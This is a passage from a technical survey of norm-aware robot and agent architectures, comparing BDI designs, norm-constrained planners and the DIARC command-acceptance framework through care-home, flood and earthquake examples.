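| A desire | Stays out | Stays out | Enters |
| An obligation to obey staff | Depends on the order of the rules | Depends on the order of the rules | Depends on the order of the rules |

In the last row, the conflict is between obligations, so the order of the components can't settle it. Broersen and colleagues wrote one version of their prototype in the programming language Prolog so that the rule nearer the top of the list takes priority.

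A fixed order can also give absurd results in cases the designer didn't foresee. Broersen and colleagues describe a person who intends to go to the cinema, is obliged to visit his mother, and goes to the cinema unless he reconsiders. That may be acceptable, but a BIOD robot, which puts intentions before obligations, would by the same logic keep delivering a newspaper when it passed a resident who had just fallen. A BOID robot, which puts obligations first, can fail in a similar way. If it had to be back at its charger by nine, it would abandon a resident it was steadying on the stairs if steadying the resident was only an intention.

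Dastani and van der Torre acknowledge that an agent may rank some obligations above some desires, but other desires above other obligations. They suggest splitting each component into smaller ones. This could fix both examples. With enough splitting, though, the designer ends up ranking the rules almost one by one, and "social" and "selfish" no longer describe the robot very well.

Some duties are easy to miss because they arise only after a choice. Broersen and colleagues borrow the example of Al, who owes one task to Bob and an incompatible one to Chris. If Al isn't going to do Bob's task, he has to tell Bob. Suppose skipping the task would do little harm, but failing to tell Bob would make Al seem very unreliable. That risk should affect Al's choice, yet the duty to tell Bob doesn't arise until Al has decided not to do his task.

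The full version of BOID therefore works out several complete sets of conclusions before it selects one. Broersen and colleagues list six ways to select, such as picking at random or taking the set with the most desires. They admit all six have drawbacks and leave the matter for later research.

Their evidence is a prototype that they used to try out different types of agent on their examples. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues report in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* that BOID has had little practical use. They blame a lack of robust implementations, how much computation richer languages would need, and the difficulty of understanding how the rules in a complex set will interact.

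### Breaking a norm knowingly or for a price

BOID agents can break obligations because of how their rules are ordered. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes the agents in *Deliberate Normative Agents* (Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues, 2000) as aware of the norms around them and able to choose whether to violate one in a specific context.

Broersen and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be able to drop some obligations when norms conflict. They are answering the objection that a program should never break its rules, just as it should never fail. In the care home, a robot that can't break the bedroom norm will leave an injured resident on the floor unless somebody remembered to write that exception. But a robot that can break norms may also break them when it shouldn't, so its reasons for breaking a norm need as much checking as the norm itself.

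NoA, Kollingbaum and Norman's architecture, comes much closer to always complying, except when norms conflict. Meneguzzi and colleagues say it replaces the agent's goals with the fulfilment of norms. According to Tufiş and Ganascia, NoA has beliefs, plans and norms, and each norm specifies whom it applies to, which activity it regulates and when it starts and expires. When a new norm arrives, the agent checks whether it is consistent with the norms it already has.

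This approach suits a robot with no goals of its own. Tufiş and Ganascia object that the check ignores the agent's other commitments, so they extend it to cover intentions as well. There is little evidence for NoA. According to Meneguzzi and colleagues, its designers illustrated it with simple plans for moving toy blocks and reported no tests.

Other designs, such as Neto, da Silva and de Lucena's *NBDI*, use norms that define rewards for fulfilment and punishments for violation. The n-BDI architecture, which Tufiş and Ganascia attribute to Criado and colleagues, also stores a sanction and a reward with each norm, and it gives beliefs and desires degrees of strength. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes another framework, in which designers can give agents social, rebellious or opportunistic profiles that rank goals differently.

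Numerical sanctions work well when money covers most of the harm, as with Amazon's cancellation fee, but less well for the bedroom door, where the sanction is only a number that a designer chose to represent the resident's privacy. Criado's group later built MaNEA, which also accounts for uncertain facts and for how important and relevant a norm is in context. Meneguzzi and colleagues call MaNEA very expressive but expect designers to struggle with its many numbers, whose combined effect may be hard to predict.

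### Restricting only the steps a norm touches

An earlier system by Meneguzzi and Luck, Normative AgentSpeak(L), enforces norms by editing the plan library. It suppresses plans that would violate a prohibition and adds plans that fulfil obligations. Each norm can cover only a very specific use of a plan or every use of it. To keep a robot out of rooms 10 to 14, a designer would have to write five norms or stop the robot from visiting any room.

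Meneguzzi and colleagues' newer design, ν-BDI, lets a norm include a constraint, such as "do not enter room X, where X is between 10 and 14". The plan for visiting a room stays in the library, and the program considers each possible room number.

Their worked example is a flood. Area 1 is at high risk, and areas 2 to 5 are not. The only plan is to isolate area 1, evacuate its people to another area, and send in an emergency crew from a third area, which must have a higher number than the refuge. Two norms apply:

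- Do not evacuate people to an unsafe area.
- Once a high-risk area is clear of people, send a crew there from one of the next three areas. For area 1, these are areas 2 to 4.

Isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, so the first step of the plan triggers the ban on using area 2 as a refuge. A program that checked only the norms active at the start would miss this. ν-BDI simulates every option step by step and updates the norms after each action. It then scores the option:

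utility = base value + (norms fulfilled × w₁) − (norms violated × w₂)

With a base value of 0 and both weights set to 1, the six options score as follows:

| People go to | Crew comes from | Refuge norm | Crew norm | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
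| Area 3 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

The agent picks the fourth option, the only one that complies with both norms. Other options tie at zero because each fulfills one norm and violates the other, even though one sends people to an unsafe area and another merely brings the crew from too far away. Giving each norm its own weight would help, but someone would have to choose the weights.

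The base value can also override the norms. If the first option had a base value of 3, perhaps because the journey was shorter, it would total 3 and beat the compliant option's 2. The agent would then knowingly move people into danger. Meneguzzi and colleagues want agents to have this freedom because a rescue vehicle may need to break a rule to reach a critically ill survivor. Designers who disagree can have the program reject any plan with a foreseeable violation, or limit the number of violations it accepts.

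Adjusting how strictly an agent follows norms can't make up for a missing plan. Suppose areas 4 and 5 are also at high risk. The agent's only remaining option is to send people to area 2, which is unsafe, and bring the crew from area 3. A strict agent would leave everyone in the flood, while a lenient one would move them to area 2. Sending the people to area 3 and bringing the crew from area 2 would comply with both norms, but the agent can't consider this because its plan requires the crew's area to have the higher number.

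Tufiş and Ganascia call it a strong inconsistency when every available plan for fulfilling an obligation conflicts with another norm, and weak consistency when at least one plan avoids the conflict. An agent that detects a strong inconsistency can report it to a person, but to resolve it on its own, the agent needs a planner that can create new sequences of actions.

ν-BDI also assumes that every action succeeds, so it judges plans by their intended effects. It can detect some conflicts between norms but leaves their resolution to other methods. Meneguzzi and colleagues tested it on the hypothetical evacuation and concluded that the extra computation stays within reasonable bounds. That is useful to know, but it doesn't tell us how the agent would cope with a blocked road or a wrong report about which areas are safe.

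### A household robot and a hungry baby

*A Normative Extension for the BDI Agent Model* (Tufiş and Ganascia, 2014) applies its reasoning cycle to a household robot from John McCarthy's short story "The Robot and the Baby". The robot, R781, is looking after Travis, a sick baby who won't eat. A design rule forbids R781 to love him. When R781 tells Travis's mother that he needs human love, she angrily orders the robot to love him itself.

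The program stores the order as an obligation. The mother gave no start or end, so the obligation applies at once and indefinitely. It clashes with the design rule, and the program looks for the largest sets of actions that don't contradict each other. It finds two:

- love Travis, feed him and heal him;
- don't love Travis.

Feeding appears only in the first set because, in the robot's plan library, a baby has to receive love before he will eat. The robot also has a belief that not loving someone has worse consequences than healing them, so it chooses the first set and breaks the design rule. In the story, it disguises itself as a human and imitates a mother talking to her son.

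The robot's choice is sensible, but Tufiş and Ganascia largely determined it in advance. The robot looks up a prewritten comparison rather than predicting what will happen to Travis, and it would let him starve if that comparison were reversed. The obligation would also outlast his illness, since nothing makes it expire. For simplicity, the program treats anyone who sends it a norm as a trusted authority, which would be risky in a care home with many visitors.

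Tufiş and Ganascia implemented the agent and this scenario with Jade and Jadex, two software tools for building agents. They report no trial on a physical robot and concede that it is hard to find a way to evaluate such an architecture. As a start, a tester could vary the scenario by making the baby healthy, changing who gives the order or removing the belief about consequences, and count how often people agree with what the robot does.

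### SONAR in conversation with people

Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad (2024) tested a norm-aware BDI agent with people. Their system, SONAR (short for "social norm aware robots"), combines a BDI agent with fuzzy rules and a language model, and it controlled a Nao humanoid.

Several small programs process the robot's sensor data, and another combines their results every 0.2 seconds. Fuzzy rules then give the situation a social meaning. A short distance to the other person suggests a personal situation, a medium distance a social one and a long distance a public one. Norms use these meanings as conditions. For instance, if someone is at a social distance and the robot hasn't greeted them, it must greet them and must not start on any topic until it has. The norm that requires a greeting gives the BDI agent the goal of greeting the person.

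DialoGPT, a language model trained on Reddit discussions, generates many of the replies. Further rules adjust how the robot delivers them, for example by lowering its voice in a personal situation.

SONAR's designers gave its goals a fixed order, so the robot doesn't weigh them afresh each time. Greeting comes first, then commands such as shutting down, then posture, and ordinary replies last. Another norm forbids the robot to shut down unless an administrator asks. These rules are harmless when a volunteer sits down for a chat, but if a stranger ran in to stop a malfunctioning robot, it would be absurd for the robot to greet them first and then refuse. Because the designers also wrote the rules so that they wouldn't conflict, the experiment tested whether the robot could recognise a context, but not whether it could choose well between a norm and a goal.

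In December 2022, 25 adults at Delft University of Technology talked to two versions of the robot, for up to ten minutes each and in random order. Both versions used the same language model, but the baseline only replied to what people said. The participants greeted the robot, put on a captain's hat so that it would treat them as a superior, told it a secret, showed interest in an object and said goodbye. The SONAR version responded as follows:

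| Task | Right response | Response at the wrong time | No response | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 24 | 0 | 1 | 96% |
| Captain's hat | 25 | 11 | 0 | 100% |
| Secret | 18 | 9 | 2 | 72% |
| Interest in an object | 13 | 26 | 16 | 52% |
| Goodbye | 16 | 3 | 9 | 64% |

The average success rate was 77%, but this figure leaves out responses given at the wrong time. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad's measure of accuracy, which includes them, averaged 63% and fell to 26% for the object task. In that task, the robot often misread where people were looking, failed to recognise some objects and sometimes named the wrong one.

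The captain's hat is the clearest example of a good norm with a badly defined context. The robot was supposed to show respect to a captain, but its rule only required a captain's hat to be visible, so the robot sometimes switched to the subordinate role while the hat was still on the table. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad suggest requiring that the person be wearing the hat.

Nobody moved much when telling a secret, although the designers had expected some people to move closer. The robot therefore had to rely on keywords, which led to errors. The 72% figure slightly understates its performance because it counts five people who skipped the task. The robot responded correctly to 18 of the 20 people who told a secret.

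At the end of the conversation, the robot sometimes deliberated for so long that the person left before it said goodbye. The cause wasn't clear from the logs. Average reply times can hide the delays that matter most in a robot that has to react to people. The SONAR version took only slightly longer on average than the baseline (1.87 seconds compared with 1.53), but the standard deviation rose from 0.61 to 3.29 seconds, so a few replies were very late.

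Participants gave the SONAR version significantly higher ratings on 21 of about 65 questions. They found it more sociable and considerate, and the largest difference was in how appropriate its behaviour seemed. With that many questions, chance alone might produce about three significant results, so the overall preference is probably real. The paper's abstract also mentions higher trust, but the questionnaires showed no significant difference in perceived trust, only a greater willingness to follow the robot's advice.

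It isn't clear that participants preferred the SONAR version because of its norms. It also started conversations, asked questions and moved more expressively. Of the 23 people who noticed a difference between the versions, eight described the baseline as more passive. A third version, equally lively but without the norms, would have helped to separate the effect of the norms from that of the liveliness. Most participants were PhD students or researchers, who may react differently from care-home residents.

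Another part of SONAR learns what vague words in a norm mean in a particular society, such as how many metres count as a "medium" distance. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad tested it only in simulation. The robot already had the rules and adjusted the meanings over 1,000 observations. Its estimates quickly settled close to the correct values, even when the program mislabelled a fifth of the situations. This could save designers from guessing thresholds, but the robot can also learn people's bad habits, such as treating shouting as a medium volume in a care home where the staff tend to shout.

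### Carrying commitment into newer agents

Some recent work applies the BDI model to agents built around generative AI. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* recommends checks at three points. An adoption filter determines when a possible goal becomes an intention, perhaps after a person approves it. An execution monitor tracks whether circumstances still support the intention and checks for problems such as policy conflicts. A reconsideration policy specifies how often and after which signals the agent should replan.

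These checks could help the BIOD robot at the bedroom door. The adoption filter would probably accept the cup task, because the robot doesn't yet know whether anyone will answer. When nobody does, the monitor could report a conflict with the bedroom norm, and the robot could drop its intention or ask the assistant what to do.

*Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* addresses a related problem in how programmers write plans. It proposes extending plans to include reactions as well as steps towards a goal. A plan for fetching the cup could then include what to do if the resident says "please leave" while the robot is already in the room.

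The designer still has to choose which signals make the robot reconsider. The robot will carry on past the resident on the floor if there are too few, but it may start to dither like Winfield's e-puck if there are too many.

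## Planning ahead under norms

A BDI agent that reconsiders its intentions at the right moment may still have no acceptable option left. Suppose a care home keeps robots out of the bedroom corridor after nine at night, and the corridor takes two minutes to cross. At one minute to nine, a robot checks whether it may enter, finds no rule against it and sets off. At nine it is halfway along. Going on, turning back and standing still all keep it in the corridor, so every remaining action breaks the rule. Each check was correct when the robot made it. The Pac-Man agent with a scared ghost on either side had much the same problem.

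Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein call ethical governors myopic in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* because governors consider only the immediate reaction at each step. They count Winfield's rescue robots among the governors, which is a little harsh, since the engine on his e-puck simulated ten seconds ahead. But that engine compared single actions, whereas a norm-aware planner looks at whole sequences. At one minute to nine, the planner would predict that entering the corridor leads to a violation a minute later, and it could have the robot wait or go another way.

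### Norms as constraints or as costs

Builders can have the planner treat norms as hard constraints and discard any sequence of actions that breaks one, or have it keep the sequence and subtract a penalty from its score. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* calls the first approach regimentation, which leaves the agent no choice, and the second enforcement, which lets the agent violate a norm and take the consequences.

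In the care home, suppose the assistant wants the cup within half an hour, but the resident has gone out for the day, so nobody can give the robot permission to enter the bedroom. Fetching the cup takes fifteen minutes. Delivering another resident's tablets takes five, and they are due in ten. The penalties, which are invented, are 20 for late medicine, 6 for entering uninvited and either 4 or 7 for disobeying staff:

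| Plan | Norms broken | Cost if disobedience is 4 | Cost if disobedience is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the cup, then deliver the tablets | Bedroom, medicine | 26 | 26 |
| Deliver the tablets, then fetch the cup | Bedroom | 6 | **6** |
| Deliver the tablets and leave the cup | Obedience | **4** | 7 |
| Do nothing | Obedience, medicine | 24 | 27 |

With hard constraints, the planner finds no acceptable plan, because the plan in every row breaks at least one norm. If the robot then stands still, this amounts to following the plan in the last row, which breaks two norms and leaves a resident without tablets. The robot therefore needs a sensible fallback, such as dropping the least important norm and planning again, or calling a nurse.

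With costs, the robot always has a plan, but the plan can depend on the exact number chosen. In the same situation, it delivers the tablets and leaves the cup if disobedience costs 4, but delivers the tablets and then walks into the bedroom if disobedience costs 7. The care home staff could probably explain why late medicine is worse than an uninvited visit, but it is hard to imagine them explaining why disobedience should cost 4 rather than 7.

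Penalties also add up. Ignoring six orders at 4 each gives a total penalty of 24, which is more than the penalty for late tablets, so a robot with enough errands would let the tablets wait. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) combines temporal logic with lexicographic preferences, which compare plans on the most important value and consider the next one only to break a tie. If punctual medicine ranked first, no number of errands could outweigh it. The drawback is that if privacy ranked second, one brief step over a bedroom threshold would outweigh any number of ignored orders.

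Builders can also combine hard constraints with penalties. If the medicine and bedroom norms are hard constraints and only the obedience norm carries a penalty for violation, the robot delivers the tablets and leaves the cup, however large the penalty is. That looks like the best arrangement for this case. It works because the two hard norms don't conflict, and somebody has to check this again whenever the home adds a rule.

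### Goals worth a violation

A penalty means little until the planner can compare it with the value of what the robot is trying to do. *Practical Reasoning with Norms*, by Zohreh Shams and colleagues, puts both on one scale:

utility = values of the goals achieved − penalties for the norms violated

Meneguzzi and colleagues' ν-BDI scores plans in a similar way, but it works from a library of plans. Shams and colleagues' program builds its own plans from individual actions and can pursue several goals at once. Each action has a duration, and actions can overlap unless their conditions contradict each other. For example, nobody can build a shelter in an area that is still being evacuated.

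Their example is a software agent that proposes plans to people responding to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and requires medics, medicines and water. Setting up a survivors' camp is worth 18 and requires a secure area and a shelter. There are two norms:

- Do not build a shelter within 3 time units of detecting shocks (penalty 5).
- Stop distributing water within 2 time units of detecting poison in it (penalty 10).

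The agent can easily follow the first norm by waiting before it starts on the shelter. The formula has no penalty for waiting, even though survivors would be out in the cold.

The poison norm is more troubling. Suppose the hospital can open only if the water stays on. Leaving it on achieves both goals and breaks one norm, for a utility of 25 + 18 − 10 = 33. Stopping it achieves only the camp goal, for a utility of 18. The agent would therefore recommend supplying a hospital with poisoned water unless somebody raised the penalty above 25. The goal is part of the problem too, because it requires a water supply but not a safe one. In this scenario a person makes the final decision and would presumably notice, but a robot that carried out its own plans would not have that protection.

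Another gap in the definition of a plan is that it excludes doing nothing, because a plan must achieve at least one goal. If the only achievable goal were worth 18 and every way of achieving it incurred penalties of 30, the best plan would score −12 and still count as optimal. A builder could fix this by adding "do nothing" as an option with a utility of 0.

Shams and colleagues wrote the program in a language for answer set programming, in which the programmer describes a problem and a solver searches for every solution. They proved that the program finds all the plans their definitions allow and no others. The proof covers the search but not the values and penalties, which the user chooses.

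### Suspending a norm for a step

The earthquake planner assumes that every action has a known result, but a robot among people can't predict who will walk into a room. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz handle this uncertainty with a Markov decision process. Their simulated vacuum-cleaning robot has up to four norms, each consisting of a temporal-logic formula and a weight:

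- Keep all the rooms clean (1).
- Do not talk to people while they are speaking (5).
- Do not get damaged (200).
- Do not injure people or allow them to come to harm (40,000).

The method they started from, which maximises the chance of satisfying every formula, breaks down when that is impossible. The person in the simulation keeps making messes, so the probability that the rooms are always clean is zero whatever the robot does. All policies then tie, including one that never cleans at all. Kasenberg and Scheutz solve this by letting the robot suspend a norm temporarily and pay for it:

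1. A program turns each formula into an automaton, a small state machine that follows which facts are true at each step and tracks whether the robot is complying.
2. The planner combines the automata with the Markov decision process, so each state describes both the rooms and the status of every norm.
3. At each step, the robot chooses an action and also chooses, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. Suspending a norm freezes its automaton for that step and costs the norm's weight.
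4. The planner computes a policy with the lowest expected total cost.

Later violations count slightly less than earlier ones. If w is the combined weight of the norms suspended at step t, the total cost is:

cost = Σ 0.99ᵗ × w

Suspension gives the robot a reason to recover from a violation, which a plain "always clean" formula doesn't. Each dirty step adds a penalty of 1, so the robot lowers its total penalty by cleaning up.

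The tests used two rooms and one person, who had a 12.5% chance of changing rooms at each step. With only the cleaning norm, the robot vacuumed for as long as it could and then went to recharge. It accepted some dirty steps because a flat battery would have stopped it from ever cleaning again. The other scenarios forced it to choose between norms:

| Scenario | Cost of the main options | What the robot did |
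|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot but evaporates in three steps | Wait: 2.97. Vacuum: 200 | Waited, and cleaned the other room if it was dirty |
| Broken glass that would damage the robot and injure the person | Ignore for one step: at least 5,001. Vacuum: 200 | Vacuumed up the glass |
| Broken glass while the person is on the phone | Warn, then leave the glass: 103.96. Vacuum: 200 | Interrupted the call and left the glass |

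Kasenberg and Scheutz consider the behaviour reasonable in all four scenarios, but leaving broken glass on the floor indefinitely is debatable, and that decision is sensitive to the weights of the norms. There is an 80% chance that the person is still on the phone when the robot arrives, so the penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The penalty for a room that stays dirty forever is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. If the cleaning norm had a weight of 2, the penalty for leaving the glass would be nearly 204, and the robot would vacuum it up.

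The same reversal occurs if the discount factor rises from 0.99 to 0.995, because the total penalty for a mess that is never cleaned up is then 200. The discount factor is there to keep the totals finite, and few people would expect it to determine what the robot does about broken glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

The method also requires much more computation as the number of norms grows. For every physical action, the planner has to consider each combination of keeping and suspending norms. Four norms give 16 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. The number of combined states grows exponentially too. Kasenberg and Scheutz report no running times, but they concede that even moderately large sets of norms quickly become intractable.

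Most of the computation happens once, before the robot moves. That is convenient if the norms never change, but adding a norm means rebuilding the combined model. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest selecting only the norms likely to be relevant. For instance, a robot working in the kitchen could skip the bedroom rules. The selection would have to be very reliable, since a norm left out by mistake would have no effect on the plan.

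### Limiting violations across a whole policy

Svegliato and colleagues object that Kasenberg and Scheutz's approach can't guarantee ethical behaviour, because weights define both the task and the norms. This describes the vacuum cleaner fairly, since its job is one of the weighted norms, but it is less fair to the algorithm, which would put the norms ahead of any separate goal a builder added.

Svegliato and colleagues keep the task and the ethics in separate modules. The planner looks for the policy π that does the following:

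maximise V(π), subject to ρ(π)

V(π) is the expected reward for the task, and ρ(π) is a test that the policy either passes or fails. No amount of reward can compensate for failing. The test applies to the entire policy, so it covers what the robot would do later as well as its next action. Svegliato and colleagues offer three tests, each a simplified version of a moral theory:

- **Divine command theory:** the policy must have no chance of entering a forbidden state.
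- **Prima facie duties:** neglecting a duty incurs a penalty, and the expected total must not exceed a set tolerance.
- **Virtue ethics:** in each state, the policy may take only actions that a moral exemplar has demonstrated there.

They tested the method on a simulated car that could drive 10 mph below the speed limit, at the limit or 10 mph above it. Each road had a 20% chance of heavy pedestrian traffic. They measured the "price of morality", which is how much worse the car performed than one with no ethical test. Performance here means travel time:

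| Test | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exceed the speed limit | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| Also stay below the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21% | 22% | 28% |
| Duties, with a tolerance of 3 | 16% | 17% | 24% |
| Duties, with a tolerance of 9 | 8% | 7% | 19% |
| Copy cautious drivers who also avoid highways and crowded places | 41% | 94% | 30% |

With figures like these, people can discuss how much a rule would lengthen trips before the car is on the road. A town might accept a 15% longer journey to prevent speeding but reconsider a rule that nearly doubles the length of one trip.

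The tolerance limits how much the planner can violate the norms, and the planner violates them where doing so saves the most time. With a tolerance of 9, the car sometimes drove above the speed limit on the first road of its route. The tolerance applies to the average over many trips, so a single trip can exceed it. Someone still has to choose between a tolerance of 3 and one of 9, and that choice is about as hard to justify as the choice of a weight.

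The ban on forbidden states avoids that choice, but it can leave no policy at all. In a busy corridor, almost any movement carries a tiny risk of touching a resident. If touching a resident is a forbidden state, even a one-in-a-million chance rules the movement out, and standing still may be no safer. Developers find out before the robot starts work whether any policy passes the test. If none does, Svegliato and colleagues call the system unrealizable and advise the developers to reconsider its moral implications.

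Seven experts in planning and robotics also tried the method. They had to make the car break a certain rule at most once per trip on average and never speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. In one task they used the duties test, and in the other they adjusted the car's rewards directly. Every policy made with the duties test met the requirements and was as fast as possible. Most of the policies made by adjusting rewards were either too slow or broke the rule too often. The duties test took 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 for adjusting rewards.

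This is useful evidence that even experts find it hard to get norms right by adjusting rewards. However, the sample was small, at seven people, and the task favoured the duties test because a tolerance can directly express a requirement like "at most once on average".

### Norms for roles

The norms described so far apply to one robot, but many norms apply to a role that different people or machines can fill. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, group such norms into institutions. An institution, such as a game or a shop, consists of roles, actions, objects and norms. A separate list, called the grounding, assigns a robot or person to each role and matches the institution's actions and objects to real behaviours and objects.

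The demonstration used a children's game. Letters lie on the floor, and the runner has to go to each one and say a word that begins with it. The catcher follows and tries to reach the runner before the runner moves on. The program first checks whether each player can do what the role requires. One of the two robots, an mbot, could follow another player but couldn't go to a chosen letter, so it qualified only as the catcher. The other, a Turtlebot, became the runner.

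The planner then treats the norms as hard constraints and searches for a timeline of behaviours that satisfies all of them. A constraint-based planner in DIARC also treats norms as hard constraints. To save time, the timeline planner assumes that facts such as a robot's position stay constant over intervals, so it can check each interval instead of every moment. Tomic and colleagues ran the resulting plan on the two robots, then replaced the Turtlebot with a child by changing one entry in the grounding.

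A care home could use the same idea for a medicine round, with a robot filling the role on weekdays and a nurse filling it at weekends. Unlike the other planners described here, this one has controlled physical robots. The demonstration shows that the parts work together, but Tomic and colleagues do not report how often plans succeeded. A planner also cannot make a child play the part it has scheduled for them in the game.

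A formal norm can be weaker than the rule it represents, as Tomic and colleagues' definition of "must" shows. The runner is supposed to say a word at every letter, but the definition only requires the runner to perform the action at least once, and it ignores which object is involved. A runner who said one word at one letter would satisfy it. Tomic and colleagues mention that stricter versions are possible, but a builder has to notice that one is necessary.

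They also leave open how to combine institutions that apply at the same time, such as a game and the school where the children are playing it. In the care home, the rules for a card game and for a fire alarm could both apply in the lounge, and the robot would need to know which set takes priority.

### Norms that change during the task

People don't always settle their norms before the planner starts. A resident may give a robot different instructions at breakfast and at lunch, which is a problem for a method that computes a whole policy in advance. Olson and colleagues avoid this by attaching norms to individual plans. Every plan has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the agent carries it out. They add the precondition that the person concerned currently permits the behaviour.

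SocialBot's check on whether a person would permit an answer is a precondition of this kind. The program repeats the check for each question, using everything the person has said about sharing, so a new ban applies to the next question. SocialBot handled all the test dialogues correctly, and many of them included a change like this.

The drawback of this flexibility is that norms can only stop plans, so even an obligation gives the program no new goal. Olson and colleagues describe their norms as guard rails rather than motivators. The check also covers only the plan the agent is about to carry out, so a robot built this way could still enter the corridor at one minute to nine.

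### Legal rules and a learned model of the world

All these planners start with a hand-written description of the world. A robot in an unfamiliar building may have to learn one instead. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) combine legal rules with a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of an action. They tested this method on a simulated robot arm that pushes a 9 cm cube across a grid of nine cells, each about 13 cm wide.

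The law forbids the centre cell, with exceptions that depend on a coloured sign. A yellow sign requires the arm to push the cube to a yellow cell first, like showing a pass at a checkpoint. If the cube has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green and the centre becomes legal. If not, it turns red, and the cube has to stay where it is. The planner works as follows:

1. The world model converts a camera image into a long list of numbers and predicts how a push would change them.
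2. Small trained programs called probes use these numbers to estimate the cube's position and the colour of the sign.
3. A logic program applies the rules and returns what is currently obligatory, permitted or forbidden.
4. The planner grows a tree of possible plans, each up to three pushes long, and selects one. The arm makes the first push, and the process starts again.

Waldner and colleagues compared three ways of treating a predicted violation. The planner could ignore it, add a cost or prune the offending push from the tree. It rates plans by how close they bring the cube to its goal, so the cost is also a distance. Each violation counted as 6.7 cm, or half a cell. They ran each version 400 times and scored compliance with the centre rule in two ways, by whether any part of the cube entered illegally and by whether its midpoint did:

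| Treatment of violations | Reached the goal | Complied (whole cube) | Complied (midpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 99.8% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Add a cost | 95.8% | 44.8% | 55.7% |
| Prune | 66.2% | 65.5% | 94.8% |

Adding a penalty for violations kept nearly all of the success but left more than half of the runs in violation, since a short cut through the centre was often worth more than the 6.7 cm penalty. Pruning violations improved compliance but reduced success by a third. Much of that loss came from following the law. When the cube strayed into the centre, the sign turned red, and the pruning version stopped as ordered, while the penalty version often kept going.

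Even with pruning, about a third of the runs broke the rule when it applied to the whole cube. A hard constraint applies only to the planner's predictions, which were off by 3.1 cm on average. In the worst 1% of pushes, the error was at least 19 cm, which is more than the width of a cell. When the planner used the cube's true position instead, compliance with the full set of rules rose from 64.7% to 93%. Most of the failures therefore came from the model of the world rather than the legal reasoning.

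Perception errors also caused false alarms. One rule requires the arm to move the cube out of the centre after a violation. The planner with pruning received this instruction 129 times, and 68 of those times the cube wasn't in the centre. In a care home, a similar error could make a robot apologise for entering a bedroom and try to leave it quickly when it had never gone in.

Waldner and colleagues raised compliance from 64.7% to 88.7%, and also improved success, by having the planner treat the cube as 4 cm larger on each side. That margin can't cover an error of 19 cm, though, and a very wide one would leave no room to move the cube.

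The two compliance columns in the table come from the same runs but use different definitions of being "in the cell". For the version with pruning, the choice of definition changed measured compliance by 29 percentage points. A legislator who wrote "keep out of the centre cell" would probably think the rule was already precise. Waldner and colleagues recommend that each rule come with the measurement its drafters had in mind.

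They also added a rule during the task, which required the cube to return to its starting cell and cancelled any permission to be in the centre. When the rule was added, the cube was in the centre in 152 of the 400 runs, and in most of these it had been there legally. In 114 of the 152, the arm had pushed it back into a legal cell by the next time step. The cube eventually returned to its starting cell in 329 of the 400 runs. These results are encouraging for rules that change, and the test goes further than SocialBot's guard rails because the new rule required the robot to do something.

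The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, but planning took 12.5 seconds for each push. Extra norms make planning slow in Kasenberg and Scheutz's method, whereas here even removing the norms altogether would save almost no time. The delay is acceptable when a robot is pushing a cube, but too long when a resident is about to fall. A care-home robot could plan its medicine round this way, but it would still need a much faster check on its movements while the planner was running.

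## Accepting or refusing a person's command: the DIARC architecture

Planners take a robot's goals as given, but many goals begin as an order from a person, and a robot can refuse an order before it plans anything. Most published work on such refusals uses DIARC, the architecture from Matthias Scheutz's group. Jackson and Williams wrote in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2022) that they knew of no other robot architecture that could both reason about norms and ask people to clarify their commands.

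### From a spoken command to a goal

DIARC consists of separate programs, called components, that engineers can combine differently for different robots and tasks. In Jackson and Williams' version, a spoken command takes this path:

1. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text.
2. A parser turns the text into a logical formula.
3. Pragmatic inference works out what the speaker wants. It treats "Can you get the ball?" as a request for the ball, although the words only ask about an ability.
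4. Reference resolution identifies the people and objects that the speaker mentioned, such as which ball.
5. The Goal Manager checks whether the request would involve a forbidden action or state. If not, it looks for actions that achieve the goal and starts them, or waits until something more urgent is finished.

The robot's reply goes through the language components in roughly the reverse order. A belief component stores facts and draws conclusions from rules.

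DIARC translates "Could you please point to the box?" into the formula want(human, did(self, pointTo(X))), where X stands for a box that reference resolution still has to identify. The formula represents what the human wants, and the robot needs further reasons before it adopts that as its own goal.

### Five questions and one rule

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts an order:

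- **Knowledge:** does it know how to do this?
- **Capacity:** is it physically able to do it, both normally and at present?
- **Priority and timing:** can it do it right now?
- **Role:** does its social role oblige it to?
- **Permissibility:** would doing it violate a norm?

A robot asked to carry a tray lacks the capacity if its arm is broken, and has a timing problem if it is in the middle of a medicine round.

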